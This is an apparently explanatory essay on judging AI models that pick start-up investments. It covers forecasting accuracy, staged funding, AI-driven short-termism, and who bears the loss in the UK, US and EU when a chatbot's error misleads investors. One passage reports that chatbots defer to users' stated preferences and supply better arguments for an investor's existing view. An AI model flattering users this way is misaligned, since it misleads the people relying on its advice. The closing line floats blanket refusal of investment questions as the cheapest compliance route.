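ChatGPT has existed for four years. Even if its original model had made live picks since the first day with an information ratio of 1, its t-statistic would only now average 2. Developers replace their leading models much more often than every four years. An investor may have one year of results from a model when its successor appears, and one year at an information ratio of 0.5 gives an average t-statistic of 0.5.

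The old record still has some value. The fund's definition of success, its estimate of the base rate and its procedure for checking claims don't depend on the model. The fund can also still use what it learned about where to find reliable accounts and which questions expose a weak company.

The old model's precision and error rates may not carry over to a new one, even if the two have similar names. In the experiment by Mai and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 differed greatly in how often they chose the less-documented company. Models from different developers can also search very differently. When Gencay repeated the 100-strategy search with Claude Sonnet 5, the model tried 39 combinations of market signals, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1, and settled on a different kind of strategy, which lost 29% in the later period.

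Before retiring the old model, the fund can give both models the same new applications. The applications have to be new because look-ahead bias would make a rerun of old decisions unreliable. If both models choose nearly the same companies for the same reasons, the old record is a reasonable starting point for judging the new model. If they choose different companies, the fund has to restart its count of 71 investments.

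A fund can also judge its procedure instead of the model. If it always uses the latest model with the same instructions and checks, it can combine the results from all the versions it has used. After 16 years, it might learn that the procedure has worked on average. But the average would include models that had been obsolete for a decade, and it might badly understate or overstate the current model's performance.

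### Learning when results come late

People who get quick, clear feedback can develop good intuition without these formulas. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such settings *kind* learning environments. His example, quoted in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), is a meteorologist, who soon sees how the weather compares with the forecast. In a *wicked* environment, feedback is missing, misleading or late, and experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

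The feedback a fund gets from choosing start-ups is incomplete and can be misleading. The fund seldom learns what became of the companies it rejected, and its own money may help the chosen ones survive. *Seven to Ten Years* (2019), a venture investor's account of more than 1,000 early-stage investments, also observes that losses come early and winners take longer. After three years, a fund with an excellent model may have seen only failures, and could drop the model just before the successes appear.

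In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied experts such as firefighters who made good decisions under pressure, agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must contain regular patterns that help predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice with good feedback to learn them. They judged that the future value of individual shares is not predictable enough to meet the first condition. Start-ups may contain more predictable patterns, as the Kickstarter tournament suggests, but an investor who sees only a few results a decade can hardly meet the second.

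The same problem affects a partner who feels she has learned when to trust the model. After five years she may have read hundreds of its reports and be very good at spotting false citations, because she could check each one the same day. But she will have had almost no practice at recognising which recommendations turn out well, and she could easily mistake her skill with citations for skill at judging recommendations.

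When a result does arrive, people tend to read too much into it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge decisions, such as a surgeon's decision to operate. Participants showed *outcome bias*, rating the same decision, made with the same information, as better when it turned out well. If a rival buys the leak-detector company for its patents at ten times what the fund paid, the partners may conclude that the model was right about demand from water utilities, though the sale had nothing to do with demand.

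By Korteweg and Sørensen's estimates, a single result should change an investor's opinion of a venture firm only a little. In their simplified learning rule, she adjusts her estimate of the firm's skill by a fraction of the gap between the actual and expected return. That fraction is the share of variation in returns that comes from lasting differences between firms, about 3.5% for venture firms. If she expected a fund to earn 10% a year and it earned 30%, she should raise her expectation for the firm's next fund from 10% to about 10.7%.

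## Committing in stages and getting earlier feedback

The hypothetical fund may not know until the 2040s whether its model is good at choosing companies. Until then, it can limit its losses from a bad choice and ask the model for predictions that can be checked within months. An *early indicator* is something an investor can measure soon, such as next quarter's revenue, and use as a stand-in for the eventual result.

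### Paying in two stages

Suppose the fund picks ten of the 14 companies that passed its checks, and that one in ten companies of this kind is good. If it puts £100,000 into each at once, on average £900,000 goes to bad companies and £100,000 to good ones.

It could instead pay each company £25,000 now and £75,000 later if the company reaches a milestone. For the leak-detector company, the milestone might be a signed contract with the second utility. Assume that good companies reach their milestones 80% of the time and bad ones 30%. The expected amounts are then:

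good companies: 1 × (£25,000 + 0.8 × £75,000) = £85,000

bad companies: 9 × (£25,000 + 0.3 × £75,000) = £427,500

The money in bad companies falls by more than half, while the money in good ones falls by only 15%. The milestone is still a crude test. On average, 3.5 companies pass it and only 0.8 of them are good, so 77% of the second payments go to bad companies.

The benefit comes entirely from the gap between 80% and 30%. If good and bad companies passed equally often, the fund would just be investing less in both. A milestone that any busy founder can reach, such as launching a new website, doesn't help distinguish good companies from bad ones. Raising money from another investor is a better milestone, though it shows only that someone else was convinced.

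Waiting can also mean paying more for shares, because a company that has just signed a large customer will usually raise its price. Suppose a good company ends up worth ten times its initial price and a bad one ends up worth nothing.

| Plan | Expected spending | Expected proceeds | Proceeds per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £1.00 |
| Two stages, same price | £512,500 | £850,000 | £1.66 |
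| Two stages, price doubles | £512,500 | £550,000 | £1.07 |
| Two stages, price triples | £512,500 | £450,000 | £0.88 |

On these assumptions, staging stops being worthwhile when the second price is about 2.3 times the first. The fund can avoid the problem by agreeing the second price when it makes the first payment, though a founder with other offers may refuse. The fund also has to make sure £25,000 is enough to reach the milestone. Otherwise good companies will fail the test for lack of money, and the 80% will be far too high.

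Staging also lets the fund make small first payments to all 14 companies instead of choosing ten, since it found no good reason in its checks to prefer ten of them to the other four. Paying each company £25,000 costs £350,000 and leaves enough for eight second payments. About five companies should pass, and if their results are independent, the chance that more than eight pass is roughly 2%.

An investor in listed shares can do the same by buying a quarter of the holding now and the rest after the next annual results. She gains less from it because the price usually reacts to the results before she can buy.

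### Limits and exit conditions

A company can meet its milestone and still fail in year six, so the fund also needs to cap each holding based on how much it can afford to lose. For example, an investor who is willing to lose 2% of her savings on one idea can put 2% into a start-up, which may well become worthless. She can put 4% into a large listed company if she expects to sell her shares before they lose half their value.

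Companies that could fail for the same reason should share one cap. If three companies on the fund's list sell to water utilities, a single decision by the regulator could ruin all of them, so £300,000 spread across the three is effectively one bet. The same reasoning supports a cap on all the money that depends on one model's choices, at least while the model has almost no track record.

An exit condition specifies an event, a date and what the investor will do. An investor in the manufacturer with the new factory might plan to sell if the factory hasn't opened by the end of 2027. This tests the reason for buying. A rule to sell after a 25% fall in price is easier to apply and limits the loss on most days, but it also makes the investor sell a sound company when the whole market drops, and the price can fall far below the limit overnight.

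A start-up investor usually can't sell her stake, so the only way she can pull back is to refuse the next payment. The deadlines for her conditions therefore have to come before that payment is due.

She should write them down before she invests, because afterwards she will want to find reasons to wait. A language model may not correct her, because models often defer to preferences that users state. If she asks a chatbot whether to stay invested and adds that she still believes in the founders, it may agree with her and give her better arguments for her view.

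### Forecasts that resolve within months

A statement such as "demand looks strong" is too vague to score, so the fund asks the model for a probability, a deadline and the document that will show whether the predicted event happened. Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting studies since the 1980s, checks the wording of questions with a *clairvoyance test*. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives vague wording as one reason why old predictions are so hard to judge.

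The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of such forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − result)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are four invented forecasts about the leak-detector company.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
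|---|---|---|---|
| The second utility signs by 30 June | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Annual revenue at least doubles by 31 March | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| The company hires a sales director by 31 March | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The German rival wins a British utility by 30 September | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.125 |

A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 70% chance, she can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 by saying either 90% or 50%. A model that writes "almost certain" in every entry will therefore do badly unless nearly everything it predicts happens.

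A Brier score means little without a comparison, because easy questions produce low scores. If start-ups reach 30% of milestones like these, a forecaster who knows only this rate and says 30% every time will score 0.21. The fund should compare the model's score with this baseline and with a colleague's score on the same questions. With five forecasts for each of 20 companies, it could have 100 results within a year, although the five forecasts about one company tend to come true or fail together.

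### How well models forecast now

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the best way to test a forecaster is to ask questions nobody can answer yet, wait, and score the predictions. ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this continually. It takes some questions from data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, and others from prediction platforms, where people forecast elections and similar events.

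ForecastBench compares the models with *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that GPT-4.5, then the best model on the test, had a Brier score of 0.101, against the superforecasters' 0.081. Always putting 68% on the right answer would score 0.101, and always putting 72% on it would score 0.081.

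The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, the best of them, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction platforms, which no model had done before. These questions often concern one-off events, so a model can't answer them just by looking up a trend.

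Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with predictions superforecasters made in 2024, rather than with superforecasters' current performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in their staying ahead, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem, because people and programs answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the programs had trailed by 20.03 points. In the 2026 contest, individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 programs trailed by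 12.08 points, so combining many forecasts does not remove the need to choose good ones.

An investor with an ordinary chatbot should expect somewhat worse forecasts. Most of the leading forecasters are specialised systems that search for recent information and combine several models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind them. He also reports that, in a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The fund asks conditional questions all the time, such as whether a company will reach its milestone *if* it receives £25,000.

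The benchmarks also favour subjects with plenty of public information. A model can read hundreds of articles about an election, but perhaps none about a water utility's trial of a leak detector. The results are still a good reason to ask a current model for forecasts, and the fund can use its own 100 questions to test whether the skill extends to companies with little public information.

### From next spring to the next decade

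A model that forecasts next spring well may still be poor at forecasting 2034. Few studies can test whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy, because the test requires precise forecasts recorded decades ago. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that specialists and well-informed generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders.

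Some of these forecasts held up well. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports an AUC after 25 years of 0.97 for specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons and 0.89 for generalists', where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The highest AUC for forecasts about borders was 0.86, at five years, and specialists did no better than generalists. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders than for nuclear weapons.

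In that last result, long-range forecasts lost accuracy sooner in areas where expertise hadn't improved short-range ones. So if the fund's model can't beat the base rate on next year's contracts, the fund has little reason to rely on the model's forecasts for the next decade.

A good short-range score is weaker evidence in the other direction. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, and they point out that it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to become a nuclear power. Start-ups change quickly, and the reasons a utility signs a contract next spring may have little to do with whether the company can hold off a larger rival in 2032. The study also had small samples, and its forecasters were all human and were rushed. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a reply to the study, suggests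 that expertise helped with nuclear weapons because the subject is so technical. If so, a model that knows water engineering may be better at judging whether the detector will still work in ten years than whether customers will still want it.

The fund can run one test of the long-range forecasts today, by checking whether they agree with the short-range ones. If a company has the same chance *f* of failing in each year, and the years are independent, its chance of failing within *T* years is:

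1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A company with a 10% chance of failing each year has a 57% chance of failing within eight years. People tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up. Suppose the model gives the leak-detector company a 10% chance of failing in the next year and a 20% chance of failing within eight. These answers are consistent only if the danger nearly disappears after the first year, and the model should be able to explain why it would. If it can't, there is reason to distrust at least one of the numbers. A forecast that passes this test may still be inaccurate.

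### A record to compare with

Knowing how an investment turned out changes how people remember the decision. So on the day it decides, the fund saves the exact model version, the full prompt, the documents the model read, the reasons and forecasts it gave, and every name on the list, including rejected ones. It sends a copy to someone outside the firm, such as its accountant, so that nobody can alter the record later without being noticed.

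The reasons are as important as the names because they let the fund record a lucky sale as a profit without counting the analysis as correct. Recording the model version lets the fund separate one model's results from those of its replacement.

To learn whether the model chose well, the fund also has to follow companies that the model didn't choose. It can use the 20 companies it already drew from the register to test the list. Following them takes little work. Companies House shows whether a British company is still trading, and companies must report new share issues, which reveals most later fundraising.

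Suppose that after two years 12 of the model's 20 companies have raised more money or doubled their revenue, compared with eight of the 20 chosen at random. Luck would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in six. It would produce a gap at least as large as 14 against six only about one time in 80. Even that result would be evidence about early indicators, not yet about returns.

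The comparison covers all 20 companies the model named, including the six the fund dropped. Comparing the 14 it kept with the six it dropped shows whether the checks helped. If most of the six do well, the fund has been too strict, which it would not have noticed without tracking them.

The fund's money helps the companies that receive it, which complicates the feedback. If the fund can afford only ten of the 14, it can choose the ten at random. The four left out then give a rough idea of how similar companies fare without the money, though four are too few for a firm conclusion.

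### Questions that won't resolve in time

The fund will have to wait until the next decade to score a forecast of whether the leak-detector company will lead its market in 2034. Researchers have looked for ways to reward good forecasts before the outcome is known, by comparing forecasters with each other.

In *reciprocal scoring*, an organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person for predicting the other group's median answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that a forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and honest should submit her own best estimate, because that is also her best guess at their median.

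The obvious weakness is that a group can agree on a lazy answer. If three forecasters are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they can all win the prize by saying zero. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy fails if the forecasters know that at least one of them always does the work, if the prize is worth the effort, and if careful forecasters expect to reach the same answer.

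Researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. They were randomly assigned to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on accuracy, the second competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third entered a lottery that ignored their forecasts. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, respectively. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring by results, and both did better than the lottery. On a second measure, which used the full range people gave for each quantity, scoring by results had a small but statistically significant advantage.

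This is good evidence that the method gets people to try. It is much weaker evidence that they would be right about 2034, because they were predicting proven experts' answers to questions those experts could answer well.

Reciprocal scoring also rewards forecasters for leaving out information that the other group doesn't have. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.5% in a team of 50 and 73% in a team of three. This flaw is a particular problem for investors. A small fund hopes to profit from facts that few others have noticed, but a small reciprocal panel would reward its members for ignoring them.

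Running the panel with language models instead of people would be cheap, but models tend to share errors. If three models all overrated well-publicised companies, they would earn high reciprocal scores because they agreed with each other.

A *self-resolving prediction market* uses a different arrangement. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier predictions and add their own. After each prediction, the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last prediction then stands in for the truth, because the person who made it had seen everyone else's. The last few participants receive a flat fee, and every earlier one receives a payment in proportion to:

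r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)]

Here *p* is the previous participant's probability, *q* is the participant's own and *r* is the final one. Suppose the current estimate that the leak-detector company will lead its market is 20%. A participant who has spoken to several utilities raises it to 30%, and the market closes at 40%. She receives 0.08 because she moved the estimate towards its final value. If she had cut it to 10%, she would have owed 0.21.

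Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and don't mind risk. It also assumes that, given the true outcome, each person's information is independent of everyone else's. Language models trained on much the same text violate that assumption, and so do investors who have all read the same press release.

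*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review of such methods, is sceptical of them. It compares such a market to a financial bubble because nothing outside the market determines the payments. It also dismisses one apparent success, a market on whether scientific experiments would replicate, in which 75% of the predictions were correct. The researchers settled the bets on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the participants had believed that real results would decide their payments, so the market's accuracy isn't evidence of how people behave when they know that their payments depend only on other people's opinions. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves describe tests of related methods as few, with mixed results.

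Both methods are modestly useful to a small fund. They give a group a reason to think carefully about a distant question and put a number on it, which is better than leaving the model's prediction unexamined, but the fund can't use them to determine whether the number is right.

### When the indicator replaces the goal

Early feedback could make the fund worse at choosing long-term investments. Once it pays for milestones and scores forecasts for next spring, everyone involved has a reason to focus on short-term results. A founder who needs a signature by June may offer the utility a ruinous discount. A partner who wants a good Brier score may favour companies whose next year is easy to predict, whether or not they are promising.

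Professional investors seem to have moved in this direction. In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, Huang and You studied 3,642 actively managed US stock funds from 2010 to 2023. They counted a fund as using AI from the quarter it first hired a manager with AI expertise, and compared each fund's trades with the later earnings of the companies it traded. If a fund tends to buy before earnings rise and sell before they fall, its trades contain information about those earnings.

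After funds adopted AI, their trades became more closely linked to earnings over the following year and less closely linked to earnings in the third year. Compared with matched funds that hadn't adopted AI, the changes were about equal in size (0.50 and −0.53 in the study's units). The pattern also appeared among shares that a fund had held throughout, so the funds hadn't simply moved into companies with more predictable short-term results. The funds that adopted AI also traded more, with portfolio turnover rising from 0.60 to 0.81 while turnover at the matched funds hardly changed. However, the estimated increase shrank to 0.05 once Huang and You controlled for other differences.

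Huang and You attribute the shift to AI being most helpful for near-term forecasts. A program can learn from thousands of quarterly results, but even decades of history contain few independent examples of what happens to companies over several years. Information about the next quarter also pays off sooner and with less risk. A fund with limited attention therefore focuses more on the near future, which may be sensible for the fund. But the share prices of companies with many AI-using owners came to reflect near-term earnings more and distant earnings less, and those companies' investment followed their share prices less closely.

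Hiring a manager with AI expertise may change a fund in ways unrelated to the software. Huang and You address this partly by looking at 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. After that, funds that already used AI shifted further towards the short term, as one would expect if the technology were responsible. But most of the data predate ChatGPT and describe older kinds of machine learning. A language model can read a company's strategy documents and reason about its rivals, so it could in principle help with the third year as well. Huang and You mention this possibility, and their data can't rule it out.

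The fund can reduce the danger by choosing indicators that a company must reach on the way to leading its market, such as a contract at full price with a second utility. The company can't easily sign that contract while moving away from the larger goal. Total revenue is a worse indicator, because the company could raise it by selling something unrelated. The fund should use the Brier score only to decide how far to trust the model's forecasts, not to rank the companies. Some companies, such as one developing a new pipe material that needs four years of testing, will have nothing to show by next spring however good they are. A fund that wants to own any of them has to set aside money that isn't tied to early milestones, and accept that it will have almost no early evidence to guide it.

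## Who is responsible when the error surfaces

Suppose that in January 2027 three people each invest £10,000 in the leak-detector company because of the same generated entry, according to which no rival sells a comparable detector. Ruth reads the entry in a conversation with a chatbot. Priya's financial adviser copies it into his recommendation. Helen owns her share through the invented fund. The German manufacturer then wins the remaining utilities as customers, the company closes in March 2034, and the lender takes whatever is left.

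The claim about rivals was already false in 2027, and a product search would have exposed it. All three investors relied on the same error and lost their money, but their chances of recovering any of it are very different.

### A private investor and a chatbot

Ruth has almost nobody to complain to. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat customers, doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots. A British business needs the FCA's authorisation to give financial advice, meaning a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. The FCA explains in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that general-purpose tools aren't set up to give such advice, while a tool built specifically for it would probably fall under the FCA's rules. So Ruth can't go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and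 financial firms, or to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers of failed firms.

She could sue the company that runs the chatbot. English law can make someone liable for a careless statement if they took responsibility for its accuracy, but the main providers disclaim that responsibility. OpenAI tells users in its terms of use not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. Its October 2025 usage policies also bar tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Google tells users not to rely on its generative AI services for financial advice. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms went further and forbade users to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities.

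OpenAI's standard terms also cap its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. British consumer law can override unfair terms, so a court might not enforce these clauses. But Ruth would still have to persuade the court that she reasonably relied on an answer after the provider had told her not to, and the case could easily cost more than the £10,000 she lost.

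If she bought the shares through a regulated crowdfunding platform, the platform had to warn her about the risks and assess whether she understood them, but it didn't have to check what a chatbot had told her. To bring any claim, she would need the saved conversation, with its date and the name of the model, because otherwise she couldn't prove what the chatbot wrote.

Many young investors don't realise how little protection they have when they rely on AI. On 24 July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. It found that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme or the Financial Ombudsman Service if AI advice went wrong. It also found that 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision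 based solely on AI output, though this figure doesn't show how many had done so.

In the same survey, 86% understood that they need to check the sources an AI cites. If both figures cover all the respondents, at least 24% agreed both that they need to check sources and that it is fine to make decisions based on the output alone.

A larger survey suggests that the confusion extends beyond the young. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA commissioned a survey of 5,026 users of retail financial services in April. The survey described someone getting advice about investment options from a general-purpose AI tool, and only 40% of respondents correctly answered that there was no formal route to redress.

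### A client whose adviser used a chatbot

Priya is much better protected. Before recommending an investment, her adviser had to find out about her finances, her aims and how much she could afford to lose, and could then recommend only something suitable for her. His firm also had to follow the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

The adviser can't pass the blame to the model. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA's board commissioned, says that firms and individuals remain accountable for outcomes even when they can't directly control how a model behaves or changes (quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*).

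Priya's best argument may be that the investment was unsuitable for her, which doesn't depend on the German rival. If she was a cautious investor who needed her money back within five years, a stake in a start-up was unsuitable even if every sentence in the entry was true. She can show that with the record of her circumstances and the adviser's recommendation, both from 2027.

Proving that the research was careless would be harder, because the adviser's file would need to include his request to the model, its answer and the checks he made. If the file holds only a polished letter, Priya may never learn that a model wrote the claim about rivals.

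A client complains to the firm first and can then go to the Ombudsman, which is free to use and can award more than £400,000. If the firm no longer exists, the compensation scheme may pay. But a model's error could affect many clients at once, and a small firm facing hundreds of similar complaints might fail before paying them all.

### An investor in a fund that used a chatbot

The manager of the invented fund had to choose investments with reasonable care, but didn't have to ask whether the leak-detector company suited Helen. She had bought a share of a portfolio, and the fund's documents probably warned her that most of its companies might fail.

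Agreements with private funds commonly excuse managers for honest mistakes but not for fraud or gross negligence. Helen's position would be similar in the United States, where an appeals court held in 2006 that a hedge fund adviser's client is the fund, not the people who invest in it. But a later rule prohibits advisers from misleading those investors.

Professional investors generally can't use the Ombudsman, so if Helen is one, she would have to sue. She would need the fund's record of its decision, including the model's answer and the companies the fund turned down. That record might work against her if it shows that the fund found the German rival during its checks and invested anyway, because the fund would then have made a judgement that turned out badly rather than failed to look.

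Helen has a better case if the fund misled her about its methods, for instance by promising that a person would check every claim when nobody did. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI, without having to show that their investments had done badly.

### Britain's argument over the boundary

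*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) begins its case for reconsidering Ruth's position with the scope of the present rules, which apply to particular activities, such as advising or arranging a purchase, and not to everything that influences a decision. A chatbot that knows a user's age, income and plans can produce something very like a personal recommendation without its provider clearly carrying on a regulated activity. Mills also warns that providers could introduce paid placement or referral fees before the rules change.

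He recommends that the FCA complete a review within three to six months of his July 2026 report, or by early January 2027. The review would examine when a conversation becomes advice, and whether a general-purpose tool gives advice "by way of business", as the legal test requires. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave it alone. The Treasury makes the final decision on where the boundary lies.

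Some lawyers question where the FCA draws the boundary of regulated advice. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues for serious scrutiny of the regulator's view that chatbot users receive no regulated advice. If a court rejected that view, then under current law providers could be giving regulated advice without permission. But he acknowledges real legal complications.

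The FCA responded to the review on 19 October 2026, in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. The FCA was incorporating six of the review's seven recommendations into its current work. Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but set no deadline.

The FCA doesn't want a new law, its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said in Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Three days earlier, Professional Adviser had reported Rusu's remark that the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear.

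The surveys suggest it's worth telling Ruth in a disclaimer that she has no protection, but the disclaimer wouldn't protect her. It may not change what people buy either. In the experiment on biased chatbots described earlier, telling people about the bank's financial interest didn't improve their choices.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives regulated firms examples of good and poor practice. It adds no new requirements, and firms remain responsible for AI that other companies supply. A parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026 because firms found it hard to apply the existing rules to AI. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to prepare evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

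### The United States and the European Union

American and European regulators also apply their existing rules to advisers who use AI. Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser must act in the client's best interest. In its 2019 interpretation of that duty, the SEC said an adviser must investigate an investment well enough not to rely on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". An American adviser who copied the claim about rivals without checking it would struggle to meet that standard. Brokers have a separate duty under Regulation Best Interest when they recommend securities to retail customers.

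FINRA, which oversees American brokers, confirmed in Regulatory Notice 24-09 of June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, including tools bought from outside suppliers. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, it suggested that firms log prompts and answers and record which model version they used, both of which would have helped Priya. The SEC proposed broader rules in 2023 on conflicts of interest in predictive technology but withdrew them in June 2025.

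American law is less clear about general chatbots. The Advisers Act exempts publishers of impersonal advice, such as newspapers, but a chatbot that tailors its answer to one person's savings doesn't fit that description well. Programs that place trades themselves make the question more urgent, because they may act on a recommendation before anyone reviews it. House Democrats wrote a letter about trading agents in June 2026.

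In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said that firms must act in clients' best interests whatever tools they use, and that their management remains responsible. ESMA's statement also covers employees who use ChatGPT or a similar tool without their managers' knowledge, as Priya's adviser might have done. In March 2025, ESMA warned private investors that publicly available AI tools aren't authorised or supervised to give investment advice.

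The EU's new Product Liability Directive is unlikely to help someone like Ruth, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on sale after 9 December 2026. The European Commission has abandoned a separate proposal that would have made some claims over AI easier to prove.

### Why a claim years later is weak

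A failed investment says little about the quality of the research. Suppose careful research finds a successful company 20% of the time and careless research 10% of the time. Before the result, a judge thinks it equally likely that the adviser was careful or careless. The company then fails, which happens in 80% of careful cases and 90% of careless ones. The probability that the adviser was careless is now:

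0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

The failure has raised it only from 50% to 53%. Even if Priya proves carelessness in some other way, the adviser can reply that a careful choice would probably have failed too. This is another reason a complaint about suitability is stronger, because she can argue that the money should never have gone into a start-up.

The model that wrote the entry will probably be gone by 2034, and its successor's answer to the same question would not be evidence about the original, so the claim depends on documents from 2027. But British and American rules generally require advisers to keep such records for only about five years, which means the adviser could lawfully destroy Priya's file before the company closed.

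Time limits create a further problem. The table applies the main ones to advice given in January 2027.

| Route | Time limit | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Six years from the event or, if later, three years from when the client should have known she could complain | January 2033 or later |
| English contract claim | Six years from the breach | January 2033 |
| English negligence claim | Six years from the damage or, if later, three years from when the client could have known, up to 15 years after the careless act | 2033 to January 2042 |
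| FINRA arbitration against a broker | Six years from the event | January 2033 |
| US federal securities fraud claim | Two years from discovery, up to five years from the violation | January 2032 |

When the company closes in March 2034, Priya can use only the British routes that allow for late discovery. Even these may have expired. If the adviser sent her a valuation in 2030 that showed a large fall and mentioned the German rival, the firm could argue that her three-year time limit began then. In July 2025, the Treasury proposed an absolute ten-year limit on complaints to the Ombudsman. That would still allow a complaint after a closure in 2034, but not after one in 2038.

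Many start-ups fail early, so some investors will discover a loss before the deadline. Investors whose companies survive for years on new funding are more likely to miss it.

### Duties on the day of the decision

A regulator can check what an adviser did in January 2027 without waiting to see what happens to the company. Of the steps it can check, a suitability assessment probably prevents the most harm, because it can limit a loss even when the analysis is wrong. If Priya could afford to lose only £1,000, the adviser should have recommended far less than £10,000, however convincing the entry was. The assessment wouldn't show whether the leak-detector company was a better choice than another start-up.

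Records are mainly useful later, when someone needs to work out whether a bad result came from bad luck or poor research. They can also help prevent a bad purchase indirectly, because an adviser who has to file evidence for a claim is more likely to look for it. For start-up investments, a firm should keep the record until the investment has ended, even if the rules allow it to destroy the file after five years.

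Making a named person responsible gives that person a reason to insist on both. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, firms assign responsibilities to named senior people, and the FCA can act against one who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Mills reports that no firm asked to change this arrangement. He thinks the existing rules work well when AI compares options and a person decides, but expects them to come under strain when a person only approves what the AI has prepared, or watches it act. A manager who signs 300 AI-written recommendations a day can't have read them properly, but is still formally responsible for them.

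Rusu also wants major incident reports to cover significant AI failures and *near misses*, errors that someone catches before they do harm. Such reports could give regulators much earlier feedback than complaints. If several firms report that the same model keeps inventing customer contracts, the FCA can warn others within weeks, even though the first losses might take years to appear.

Ruth had no adviser, so nobody owed her these duties. Nobody will require it, but she can do a rough version of them herself by deciding how much she can afford to lose before she asks for names, and by saving the conversation.

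### What wider regulation could cost

One solution would be to treat chatbots as advisers. Providers would then need authorisation, would have to ask about each user's circumstances and could be liable for unsuitable answers. The cheapest way to comply might be to refuse every question about investments.

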